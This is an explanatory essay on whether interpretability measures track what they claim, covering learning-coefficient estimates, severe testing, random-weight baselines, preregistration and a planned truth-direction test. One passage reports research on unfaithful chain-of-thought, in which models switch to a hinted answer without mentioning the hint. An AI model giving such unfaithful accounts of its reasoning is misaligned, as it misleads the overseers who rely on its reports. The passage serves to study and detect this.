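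They therefore tested the estimate on deep linear networks, which have many layers but can only multiply and add. A mathematician had recently worked out the exact coefficients for these networks, and the estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. For ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, no true value exists to compare with, and Lau and colleagues write that the estimates "cannot be calibrated". They recommend comparing estimates only between similar models. In such comparisons, estimates fell when the researchers chose training settings that improved accuracy on new images, so the estimates do seem to track something real.

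Lakkapragada (2025) ran similar tests on small models in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. For linear networks that pass 100 inputs through a bottleneck of width r, the theory predicts a coefficient of 100r − 0.5r². The main terms of the fitted curve were 87.3r − 0.43r², which has the predicted shape but is about 13% too low. For polynomials of degree d, the theory predicts about d/2, and the estimates were lower. For autoencoders with a bottleneck, the estimates rose in an almost straight line, which Lakkapragada had not expected and could not explain.

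He suggests that the polynomial estimates were low because the inputs lay between −1 and 1, where different polynomials could be the same function. Strictly, two different polynomials can't be equal on a whole interval, but they can be nearly equal. Between −1 and 1, x⁹⁰⁰ and x⁹⁰² are both close to zero except very near the ends, so they would be hard to distinguish by sampling. The largest polynomials also had about 1,000 coefficients and only 500 data points to determine them. The deviation is therefore more likely to come from the estimate, or from the small dataset, than from an error in the theory.

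Other researchers have found the sampler unreliable in nonlinear networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that it is not guaranteed to converge and is hard to tune when the true value is unknown. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings tuned on one network gave an estimate of 157 ± 57 on another, and the estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, which a true coefficient never is.

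### Stages in the training of a language model

The main evidence connecting the learning coefficient to circuits comes from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated its coefficient throughout training. They marked the end of a stage wherever the curve levelled off, then looked for changes in what the model did and how its attention heads behaved.

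| Training steps | Estimated coefficient | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Rises | The model learns which words tend to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Rises | It learns common longer phrases and starts to use word positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Heads that attend to the previous word develop, the first half of the induction circuit |
| 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads develop and complete the circuit |
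| After 17,000 | – | Nothing significant |

Training runs with other random starts divided into similar stages, which is a success for a method that uses no information about circuits. However, the researchers drew the boundaries first and then searched for matching changes, using measures chosen for this model. A small network learns a lot in its first 17,000 steps, so they would probably have found changes in most stages even if they had drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

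The direction of the change is also a problem. The coefficient fell during the first half of the circuit's formation and rose during the second, and the heads had already begun to work together in the previous stage. In the theory's standard example of a transition, the loss falls and the coefficient rises. A fall in the coefficient is compatible with the free-energy formula, because a lower coefficient lowers the free energy if the loss stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is an open problem. If both a rise and a fall can count as a sign that a circuit has formed, the sign is easier to find and is weaker evidence of a circuit.

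The researchers are also careful about the earlier steps. They call the connection between Bayesian learning and their method an "analogy" and leave establishing causation to future work. The February 2025 version of their paper used "Drives" in its title where the current version uses "and".

A good detector should also rarely change when no circuit forms. The learning coefficient may not meet this standard. In a second network from the same paper, trained to continue sequences of numbers, the coefficient fell steeply while many of the weights shrank to zero. The researchers suspect that the shrinking explains part of the fall, since the output no longer depended on many of the parameters. The network was also getting worse at handling unusual inputs at the time, so the fall is unlikely to reflect a new ability.

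Lakkapragada found that even the transitions can be hard to identify. He tested the idea that a transition takes longer when it lowers the free energy less. The data fitted this idea weakly in 168 of 500 small networks that switched from memorizing sums to solving them. In the polygon model, the trend matched the idea under one rule for detecting transitions but was reversed under another. He borrowed the idea from chemistry rather than deriving it from Watanabe's theorem, so its failure would not have counted against the theorem.

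### Drift without a transition

A 2026 forum post describes a direct attempt to find cases where the coefficient changes for no good reason. It reports 20 training runs of the polygon model with the same settings and different random starts. Only about a quarter of the runs showed the textbook pattern of a plateau followed by a sudden jump in how fully the network used its two dimensions. Chen and colleagues had seen transitions more regularly, but in one set of experiments they had started training near a square so that transitions would be easier to observe.

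In the runs with a clean jump, the coefficient was higher at the jump than at random moments in the same run. But the jump came well after the network had started to represent the features, so the coefficient was a sign of the jump rather than of that earlier start. The author then made the features less sparse. The network kept just two of them and went through no transition, yet the coefficient drifted about three times as far over training as under the original settings. The author concluded that this refutes the claim that drift in the coefficient tracks circuit formation.

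If the coefficient can drift further when no circuit forms, drift alone is not evidence that one has formed, so the result does refute the simplest version of the claim. But drift is the author's own proxy. The theory predicts that the coefficient will change when the learner moves from one region to another. It does not predict that the coefficient will otherwise stay still, or that its total movement will be larger in runs with a transition. The comparison also uses two different datasets, and Lau and colleagues advise against such comparisons because estimates from different settings may not share a scale. The more favourable result, that the coefficient peaks at a clean jump, needs the same caution because it rests on about five runs of one toy model.

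### A test against a known circuit

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, provide the most direct test so far. They first used interventions to find a circuit that the language model Pythia-1B uses to choose the right closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )". The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 components. They then followed every component through 154 saved copies of the model, comparing how much disabling it changed the model's predictions with how tightly the data constrained the component's parameters.

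One measure of constraint was the average steepness of the loss around a component's parameters. From one copy to the next, changes in steepness correlated at 0.51 with changes in the component's effect. Replacing each component's effect with the median for the whole model barely changed the correlation, which was then 0.50. Steepness therefore mostly followed a trend that all the components shared, so it was little help in finding those in the circuit.

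Another measure, closer to what λ means, counts the directions that the data constrain. This count did depend on the particular component. Its changes correlated at 0.47 with changes in effect for the 118 components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component comes to matter more because its effect grows along directions that the data already constrain, so the count doesn't rise. The count also kept rising as they changed a setting of the method, so it gave no single value that they could call the coefficient.

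The usual sampler did worse. With the software's standard settings, it moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size, so far that every run ended with a model that made different predictions. The estimates were negative in at least 21 of 24 cases. When the researchers kept the sampler close enough to the original weights to preserve the predictions, the result reflected almost entirely the penalty for moving away from those weights.

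An estimate from such a sampler can still look convincing. Ji and colleagues, whose settings also let the weights move too far, compared their estimate with the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last unclosed bracket was. The correlation was 0.75 over the whole of training and 0.60 after they removed the overall trend, but only 0.05 for changes between neighbouring copies of the model. Some drop was to be expected because small changes are noisier than long trends, but a researcher who wants to know when a circuit forms needs the estimate to change at the right time.

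These results come from one model and one artificial task, which the model never fully mastered. At the end of training, a more carefully sampled version of the coefficient did give a ranking of the components similar to the ranking by the effect of disabling them, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation was 0.16.

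## Would the measure have given the same result if the theory were false?

Researchers can ask how often any measure, not just the learning coefficient, would give the same result if the theory were false. They can rarely calculate the answer, but they can estimate it by trying the measure in cases where the theory has to be false, trying it on a system they already understand, or comparing it with measures that would fail for different reasons.

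### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and they must come from a test on which the hypothesis would very probably have done worse if it were false. A test that meets the second condition is severe.

Her example is a plant that may be discharging water hotter than 150°F. Inspectors take 100 measurements, which average 152 with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true temperature were 150, the average would be below 152 about 98% of the time, so the claim that the water is above 150 passes with a severity of 0.98. The claim that it is above 151 passes with a severity of 0.84. But the claim that it is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16, because if the true temperature were 153, the average would be above 152 about 84% of the time.

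Severity is closely related to the likelihood ratio. If a true theory is certain to pass a test and a false one has a 5% chance of passing, a pass has a severity of 0.95 and a likelihood ratio of 20.

A result can strongly favor a theory over one rival even if it could easily have occurred under another. If someone sees a white swan and compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all are black, the likelihood ratio is infinite, but the swan hardly counts against the possibility that 30% are white. Bayes' rule avoids this mistake if the denominator of the ratio covers every way the theory could be false, weighted by plausibility. Researchers can't always list those ways, so they may use a convenient rival instead.

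Severity also depends on how the researcher found the result. Suppose a drug trial shows no benefit overall, and the researcher then searches 20 separate groups of patients for one in which the drug seems to work. If the drug does nothing and each group has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The finding therefore has a severity of only 0.36. But the likelihood ratio calculated from the successful group's data is the same whether the researcher chose that group in advance or found it by searching.

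Many Bayesians accept this, because they hold that only the probability of the observed data matters, not what the researcher might have observed instead. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) try to fit severity into this view by arguing that a hypothesis with specific, risky predictions makes a test more informative on average. Mayo replies that this helps researchers plan a test but does not change how they judge the evidence afterwards. A Bayesian can still take the search into account by asking how probable it was that the best of 20 groups would look this good, but either way readers need to know about the other 19 groups.

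### The objection from base rates

The philosopher Colin Howson objected that a hypothesis can pass a severe test and still be almost certainly false. Dethier gives an example in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* A medical test is wrong for 5% of people who have a disease and 5% of people who don't, and one person in 1,000 has the disease. If a person chosen at random tests positive, the odds that they have the disease rise from 1:999 to 19:999, a probability of about 2%.

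Mayo replied that statisticians who know how common a disease is should use that figure to calculate the probability that a patient has it. She intends severe tests for hypotheses that have no such known frequency, which include most scientific theories. Dethier thinks this answers Howson, but considers a milder objection from Peter Achinstein. Achinstein argued that people want to know how probable a hypothesis is and that severity does not provide this. Mayo answers that scientists want to know how well a hypothesis has stood up to attempts to find its errors.

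Dethier supports Mayo with the example of a lottery that has 10,000 tickets. You can be almost certain that your ticket will lose, but you would be just as certain if it were the winning one. So a belief can be highly probable and still lack something that people want from knowledge. Mayo also describes a student from a town where only one person in 1,000 is ready for college. He passes an accurate test of readiness, but someone who relied on the town's record would still give him a 2% chance of being ready. Dethier doubts that this would persuade a committed Bayesian.

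The dispute matters more for deciding what to believe than for judging a measure. In the medical example, the positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 19, but the disease is so rare that the patient is probably still healthy. Both sides need to know how often the test gives false alarms.

Mayo emphasizes that a severe test of a statistical hypothesis is not necessarily a severe test of a theory. The inspectors' calculation, for example, assumes that their thermometers work. When astronomers tested Einstein's theory during the eclipse of 1919, they first had to show that starlight bent by more than the amount expected from Newton's theory, which was half of what Einstein predicted. They then had to show that the sun's gravity caused the bending, so they tested other explanations separately. Some of those explanations fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did.

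### When the theory has to be false

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They divided the scanned volume into 8,064 small cubes and compared each cube's signal during the photographs with its signal at rest. Sixteen cubes differed significantly, at p < 0.001, while chance alone would produce about eight on average. When the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none remained significant. The dead salmon could not have been processing emotions, so the experiment showed that an analysis common at the time could suggest that a region was processing emotions when it was not.

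Méloux and colleagues took the title of their paper from this experiment because interpretability methods can fail in a similar way. Some of these methods, for example, explain an image classifier's decision with a map of the pixels that mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change as the learning disappears. The maps from some methods did change, but those from others, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed and still outlined the object in the picture. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a trained network.

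In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on activations from ordinary language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and from copies of those models with random weights. The features received similar automated ratings in both cases.

Random weights scramble the input but usually preserve much of the information in it, so the word "cat" produces different activations from "dog". An autoencoder can find a feature for "cat", and a language model can describe it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about cats. A high average rating is therefore not evidence that training produced a network's features, though the features of trained networks may still be meaningful.

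Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked in its activations for signs of whether each review was positive or negative. Several of the main patterns in the activations correlated with the review's sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Some of those correlations may be accidents, like the active cubes in the salmon. But a probe may also succeed because the activations preserve words such as "terrible". Correcting for the number of comparisons helps with accidental correlations, but it doesn't address a probe's use of those words.

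Méloux and colleagues recommend comparing a trained network with copies of the same design that have random weights. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on the trained network and 65% of the time on the average random copy, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training then accounts for about 15 of the 30 points by which the probe beats guessing. If the probe scores higher on the trained network than on any of 99 random copies, the p-value is 1/100. When Méloux and colleagues applied such a test to probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

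The result can depend on the choice of comparison. *Interpretability As A Science*, a blog post, points out that apples may have a lot of vitamin C compared with other foods but not compared with other fruits. Similarly, an attention head may matter more to a task than a random head, but less than several others that the researcher never examined.

Méloux and colleagues call random weights "a very low bar". Comparing a trained network with a random one covers only one of the ways a theory about the trained network could be false. They want researchers to test an explanation against other plausible explanations. For example, GPT-2 small might complete the sentence about Mary and John correctly by discarding the repeated name, or by choosing the name that appears first. Comparison with a random network would rule out neither explanation. Swapping the names at the start of the sentence would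 help distinguish them, because they would then predict different answers.

Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. If several explanations then do equally well, researchers should report that uncertainty instead of presenting one as the discovery. This would make false confidence easier to spot, but researchers would still have to think of the right alternatives.

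### Systems that researchers already understand

A method can also be tried on a system that is already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. The simulated chip ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, while the researchers disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time.

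Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. A neuroscientist who found this in a brain might conclude that those parts were responsible for *Donkey Kong*. But these transistors carry out basic operations, such as part of an addition, that any program might use. The experiment correctly identified parts that a game needed but gave a misleading idea of what they did. Researchers who ablate attention heads could make the same mistake.

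When researchers plant a known circuit in a neural network, they can measure how often a method misses components of the circuit and how often it selects components outside it. Suppose 10 of a network's 100 components belong to the circuit, and a method selects 9 of them along with 18 of the other 90. It has selected 90% of the circuit's components and 20% of the others, so selection has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. But only 9 of the 27 selected components belong to the circuit. A researcher who reported only that the method found 90% of the circuit would make the method look much better than it is.

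Researchers can't be sure that a network trained in the ordinary way learned the algorithm they had in mind, but a network with a planted circuit may not resemble the networks they want to understand.

A study of language models' written reasoning shows how much this can matter. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text may not reflect how they reached the answer. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used about 1,300 pieces of reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Only 340 were unfaithful, and the study could examine the internal activations for just 221 of those. Researchers who want more examples have to create them.

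The study compared two ways of creating artificial cases. In the first, the researchers gave a model the correct answer to a mathematics problem and told it to write a justification. In the second, they took problems the model had got wrong and asked again with a hint giving the correct answer, such as "I think the answer is B". They kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They then trained probes to distinguish each kind of artificial case from genuine solutions, and tested the probes on the cases people had labelled.

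The table gives results for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 would mean the probe always ranked an unfaithful case above a faithful one, and 0.5 is chance.

| Artificial cases used for training | Labelled cases with wrong answers | Labelled cases with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to justify an answer | 0.431 | 0.557 (not significant) |
| Model given a hint | 0.616 (p = 0.017) | 0.555 (not significant) |

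The instructed justifications were the easiest kind to detect, and probes detected them in all seven models tested. But probes trained on them did not transfer to the labelled cases. Probes trained on hints did somewhat better. In another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, hints on logic questions gave this benefit but hints on mathematics problems did not. These results come from one set of human labels, so the ranking of the two methods could change. They are still a good reason to check artificial cases against real ones before using the artificial cases to approve a detector.

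Angdembay and colleagues also used the human labels to test a standard measure of faithfulness, which removes one reasoning step at a time and records how much the probability of the answer changes. If the model relied on its steps, removing them should change that probability. The measure scored 0.349, so it tended to rate unfaithful reasoning higher than faithful reasoning. One possible reason is that a model that can solve a problem can also fill in a missing step, whereas an invented justification no longer leads to the answer without it. Checking only whether the final answer was wrong scored 0.696, better than every automatic measure except a language model used as a judge.

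### When one instrument is better than two

Researchers can also use several measures of the same thing, as psychologists do when they check whether different tests of anxiety agree. How much this helps depends on how the measures fail. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann model an instrument that is reliable with probability r. A reliable instrument always gives the right answer. An unreliable one gives a "yes" with probability a, whatever the truth is.

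Suppose the instrument tests for something that is present exactly when the theory is true. If the theory is true, a "yes" can come from a reliable instrument (r) or from an unreliable one by luck ((1 − r)a). If the theory is false, only luck can produce it. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is therefore

(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a).

If r and a are both 0.5, the ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. If checking the instrument against known answers raises r to 0.9 and a stays at 0.5, the ratio rises to 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

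If the researcher wants a second reading, a different instrument is often better than the same one, but not always. When r and a are both 0.5, two "yes" answers have a ratio of 3 × 3 = 9 if they come from independent instruments, but only 5 if they come from the same instrument. When r and a are both 0.2, the ratio is 5.06 for two independent instruments and 7.25 for one instrument used twice.

This happens because an unreliable instrument with a = 0.2 rarely gives two positive results in a row. If the theory started at 50%, the probability that the instrument is reliable rises from 20% to 38% after one positive result and to 76% after two. With two different instruments, a positive result from one is weaker evidence that the other works. In this model, using one instrument twice is better than using two different instruments whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than ½.

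Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the assumption that unreliable instruments give random results. A faulty instrument may instead have a fixed bias and give the same wrong result every time. If unreliable instruments are biased in this way, a second "yes" from the same instrument about the same thing adds no information. The table compares the likelihood ratios, where a is the probability that an unreliable instrument always gives "yes".

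| r | a | One "yes" | Two from one instrument, random errors | Two from one instrument, fixed bias | One from each of two instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 7.25 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.72 |

With a fixed bias, two fully independent instruments are always better than one. Claveau found exceptions when instruments are partly independent, but only if each is at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

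When the same instrument tests two predictions of a theory, a second positive result can lower the theory's probability. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* gives an example in which an instrument is 75% likely to be reliable, and a third of unreliable instruments always report "yes". The theory starts with a probability of 50% and makes two predictions, each with a 33% chance of coming true if the theory is true and a 1% chance if it is false. When the instrument reports that the first prediction came true, the theory's probability rises to 79%. When it reports that the second one did too, the probability falls to 67%, because even a true theory would seldom get both predictions right, so two positive reports suggest that the instrument always reports "yes".

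Other assumptions about errors produce other exceptions. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes consider biased sources that sometimes give negative reports and reliable sources that sometimes make mistakes. They also find cases where repeating a study with the same setup is better than varying it.

Claveau's assumption is probably closer to how most proxies fail. A questionnaire that counts restlessness as unhappiness will do so again next year, and a language model that gives convincing descriptions of meaningless features will probably keep doing so. A second measure helps only if it doesn't share the flaw. If two measures each have a 20% chance of a false "yes", the chance that both are wrong is 4% if their errors are independent but 20% if they always fail together. Two faithfulness scores that both leave out backup components could agree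 only because of that shared omission.

### Wentworth's advice to measure many things

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives more general advice in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*. He once worked for a start-up that tested changes to its sign-up process. Reversing the order of two screens led more people to continue, and the company concluded that users cared more about the content of one screen. Wentworth later found that slow servers affected sign-ups far more than anything else. The reversal had put an extra screen before the slow step, which made the delay less noticeable.

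He turned this into two "laws" of experiment design. The first is that "you are not measuring what you think you are measuring". The second is that if you measure enough different things, you might find out what you are really measuring. He is especially critical of experiments designed to answer a single yes-or-no question, because the answer gives no clue about what caused it.

Wentworth bases the first law mainly on his own experience, and he overstates it. He argues that when researchers understand a situation well enough to measure what they intend, they can usually predict the result, so they learn nothing. The 1980s trial of heart drugs is a counterexample, because the investigators measured what they intended and the result still surprised them.

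The second law differs from the advice to use several instruments. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the researcher knows what question the instruments are meant to answer and doubts only whether they work. Wentworth is concerned with cases where the researcher has the wrong question in mind. Several accurate counts of sign-ups would have agreed with one another without revealing the slow servers.

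A reader of Wentworth's post objected that measuring more things also produces more chance correlations. Ten unrelated quantities form 45 pairs, and about two of those will correlate at p < 0.05 by chance. Wentworth recommends instruments that provide a "firehose" of information, but a brain scanner is such an instrument, and its thousands of measurements made it easy to find apparent activity in a dead salmon.

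Wentworth's best example involves changing the experiment as well as taking more measurements. In a story Richard Feynman told, an experimenter wanted rats to go to the third door along from wherever they started, but they kept returning to the door where they had last found food. He painted the doors alike, disguised the smell of the food and covered the corridor to hide the laboratory lights, but the rats still found the door. They had been recognizing the place by the sound of the floor, and they lost their way only when he laid the corridor on sand. Each change removed one cue the rats might have been using, and their behaviour showed whether they had relied on it.

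## Stating the path from theory to measurement in advance

The researcher who searched 20 groups of patients for one in which a drug worked could have avoided the problem by naming a single group beforehand. This is part of preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, measures and analyses before they see the data. Preregistration stops them from choosing an analysis for its result, but they may still commit to a measure that has little to do with their theory. To avoid that, they also have to write down how they get from the theory to the measurement.

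### What a fixed plan does and doesn't fix

Researchers usually preregister by posting a time-stamped plan on a public website, so that readers can compare it with the published paper. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. If the editors accept it, they promise to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. They can still add exploratory analyses at the end. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals have adopted it.

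*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much freedom researchers have without a plan. Suppose they want to know how well a model can predict the spread of social media posts. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, because very few posts do. The same kind of model explains only about 35% of the variation when it predicts how many reposts each post will get. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result and leave out the second.

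A preregistered plan would rule out that choice. But a researcher who had planned from the start to predict whether posts get ten reposts would also report nearly 100% accuracy, and that accuracy would be just as poor a guide to how predictable the spread of posts is.

Hofman and colleagues also asked six PhD students to preregister and carry out a small project to predict depression in American teenagers from a survey. The students could choose from 12 questions to represent depression. Two picked a question about how happy the respondent was these days, and four picked other questions. All six could have followed their plans perfectly and still predicted different things.

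A calculation shows how the two problems combine. Suppose a theory predicts an intermediate fact, for example that frequent screen users are less happy. In a loose derivation, this fact has a probability of 0.7 if the theory is true and 0.3 if it is false. In a tight one, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Researchers who can choose their analysis afterwards get a positive result 95% of the time if the fact holds and 40% of the time if it doesn't. With a fixed analysis, the figures are 80% and 5%. If the fact screens off the theory from the result, a positive result has these likelihood ratios:

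| | Analysis chosen afterwards | Analysis fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Loose derivation | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Tight derivation | 2.2 | 8.7 |

Either improvement alone leaves the evidence weak. Preregistration is worth much more to researchers who have already tightened the derivation.

### How often predictions fail in Registered Reports

In 2021, Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* reports that 56% of the main findings in the Registered Reports were negative, meaning that the prediction failed, compared with 4% in the ordinary articles. When Scheel and her colleagues excluded replications of earlier studies, about half of the findings in the Registered Reports were still negative.

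The obvious explanation is that ordinary articles leave out failures, or turn them into successes by changing the analysis or the hypothesis. O'Mahony's doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023), discusses several others. Researchers may save Registered Reports for predictions they doubt, since the journal will publish the result even if the prediction fails. More careful researchers may prefer the format. Journals that offer it may be stricter about all their articles, and only three journals in the 2021 sample published articles of both kinds that were included in the comparison. The comparison also counted only the first hypothesis in each article, and researchers writing ordinary articles may put their successes first.

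O'Mahony tested some of these explanations by matching 170 Registered Reports with ordinary articles from the same journals and period, and counting every hypothesis. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a Registered Report and 78% of those in an ordinary article. This gap is smaller than the one found in 2021 but still large, so differences between journals and the order of hypotheses can't explain all of it. But the people who classified the articles knew which kind they were reading, and the matching could not control for which hypotheses researchers chose to register.

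Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, point out that researchers commonly design studies to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Even if every prediction were true, about 20% of such studies would fail to support it. To reach a 96% success rate honestly, psychologists would need both nearly perfect hypotheses and unusually large studies. Doubtful hypotheses could explain a success rate of 44%, which is what you would expect if about half the predictions were true and studies detected 80% of real effects and gave false alarms 5% of the time.

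Parapsychology offers another check, because a reader who doesn't believe in psychic powers will find all its hypotheses about equally doubtful. *Registered reports*, an analysis of early examples from that field, found that 8.4% of 131 tests in registered studies were statistically significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in other studies. The topic of the study made no significant difference. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance, and the registered studies' rate is compatible with that (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%).

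Registered Reports also don't seem to ask duller questions. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated Registered Reports and other papers. The researchers rated Registered Reports much higher for rigour, and the study found no difference in novelty or creativity.

The comparisons are therefore good evidence that Registered Reports reduce the selection of positive results, but not that they use better measures. A prediction can fail in a Registered Report because the theory is false or because the questionnaire measured the wrong thing, and the failure rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

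### What researchers need before a test

Scheel and colleagues argued in 2020 that many psychologists preregister tests they are not ready to run. They listed six things researchers need before they can learn much about a theory from a test. The table gives an example of what can happen when each one is missing.

| What researchers need | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Clear concepts | "Grit" correlates so strongly with conscientiousness that it may be another name for it |
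| Valid measures | Researchers assume that people's stated attitude to risk and their behaviour in a risky task reflect the same preference |
| Causal relations between concepts | A diagram has an arrow from one concept to another, but nobody can say which results would contradict it |
| Boundary conditions | When a replication fails, defenders blame a changed detail that the theory never mentioned |
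| Auxiliary assumptions | A study of whether exclusion makes people more sensitive to pain fails because the participants never felt excluded |
| Statistical predictions | Researchers plan for a "medium" effect because that is the convention, whatever the theory implies |

A preregistration form mainly covers the last item. Scheel and colleagues have seen highly motivated researchers struggle to fill in the form because they don't know how strongly their experiment should affect people or how much the measurements vary. They tend to fall back on conventional numbers, which make the plan look precise, but the result can only be as informative as those guesses.

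Scheel and colleagues recommend working on the weakest item on the list first. Often this means doing research that doesn't test a hypothesis. When one group of researchers tried a standard experiment on generosity in rural Bangladesh, the participants were confused, because the experiment's designers had assumed that people everywhere read a scale of amounts from left to right. A small pilot study was enough to reveal this false auxiliary assumption. Otherwise, the participants' confused responses could have been mistaken for evidence about their generosity.

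Their longer example is research on *kama muta*, the emotion English speakers call being moved or touched. The researchers began with interviews, diaries, historical texts and observation of ceremonies. They then developed a questionnaire and checked it in 19 countries, dropping any question they couldn't translate into every language. They suspect that people feel the emotion whenever they suddenly become aware of a close bond, even if the bond hasn't changed. As of 2020 they had not tested this idea, because they had no reliable way to make people more aware of a bond. They could easily have preregistered an experiment that used an unreliable method, but they would have learned little from it.

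### Listing the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu, who found no section on identification assumptions in any of the interpretability papers they audited, propose a rule for papers that make causal claims. It has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
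3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. Test or stress at least one of the main assumptions, and say what finding would count against each of the others.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

They took the idea from economics, where researchers who claim that a policy caused a change have to say what must be true for their data to show it. Economists still argue about whether those assumptions hold, but readers know what the assumptions are. For the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small, the list of assumptions would contain the three that Lin and Liu identify for activation patching. If patching turned out to activate a dormant pathway, the researchers could still say that the circuit can pick the name, but not that the model normally uses it to do so.

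Some researchers object that interpretability is engineering. Lin and Liu reply that these researchers can describe their results without causal language. Others object that formal lists of assumptions are premature in a young field. Lin and Liu answer that every intervention already depends on assumptions, whether or not anyone writes them down, and that they are not imposing any particular theory of causation.

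The third objection, that authors will paste in standard paragraphs, is harder to answer. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from empty ones, but they also provide templates for authors to copy. The fifth part of the rule is probably the best protection. Even an author who copies a list of assumptions from another paper has to think about the particular claim to say which part of it would still hold if one of the assumptions were false.

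Many claims about features aren't yet supported by any intervention. For these, Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 1*, part of a website that grades interpretability claims, requires only a definition of the construct, the instrument, at least one result with its uncertainty, and the experiment that would justify a causal claim. Its example is a feature in GPT-2 small that seems to represent nouns. Of the 20 texts that activate it most, 18 contain nouns in the right place, but nobody has checked whether the model needs the feature or whether the feature responds to common words rather than nouns. The website grades such a claim "proposed". It would count the claim as disconfirmed if, for example, a random direction detected nouns equally well.

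### A plan for testing a truth direction

Suppose researchers suspect that a single direction in a language model's activations represents whether a statement is true. They might plan to test this as follows.

The theory is that the model uses a statement's position along one direction in a particular layer to judge the statement, whatever its topic. This is a causal claim, so a successful probe would not be enough to support it.

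To find a candidate direction, the researchers compare the model's activations on true and false statements about cities and chemistry. At this stage they can try as many layers and methods as they like. Then they fix the layer, the direction and how far they will shift the activations along it, and write down a prediction about topics they haven't used, such as sport, law and animals. Shifting the activations towards "false" should make the model call true statements false, and shifting them the other way should make it call false statements true.

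The researchers measure the percentage of answers that flip and compare it with the percentage that flip when they shift the activations equally far in each of 99 random directions. They ask about every statement in two ways, "Is this true?" and "Is this false?", and count a flip only if both answers change. Otherwise, a direction that just made the model say "no" would be mistaken for a truth direction. They predict that at least half of the statements will flip, and that no random direction will flip as many.

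Steering experiments need several random directions because a single one may have effects of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering a model in one random direction changed the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another.

The plan also depends on these auxiliary assumptions, most of which the researchers can check separately:

- The model knows the answers. They use only statements that it judges correctly, in both wordings, before any shift.
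- The shift doesn't damage the model in general. It should still be able to say, for example, which language a statement is in.
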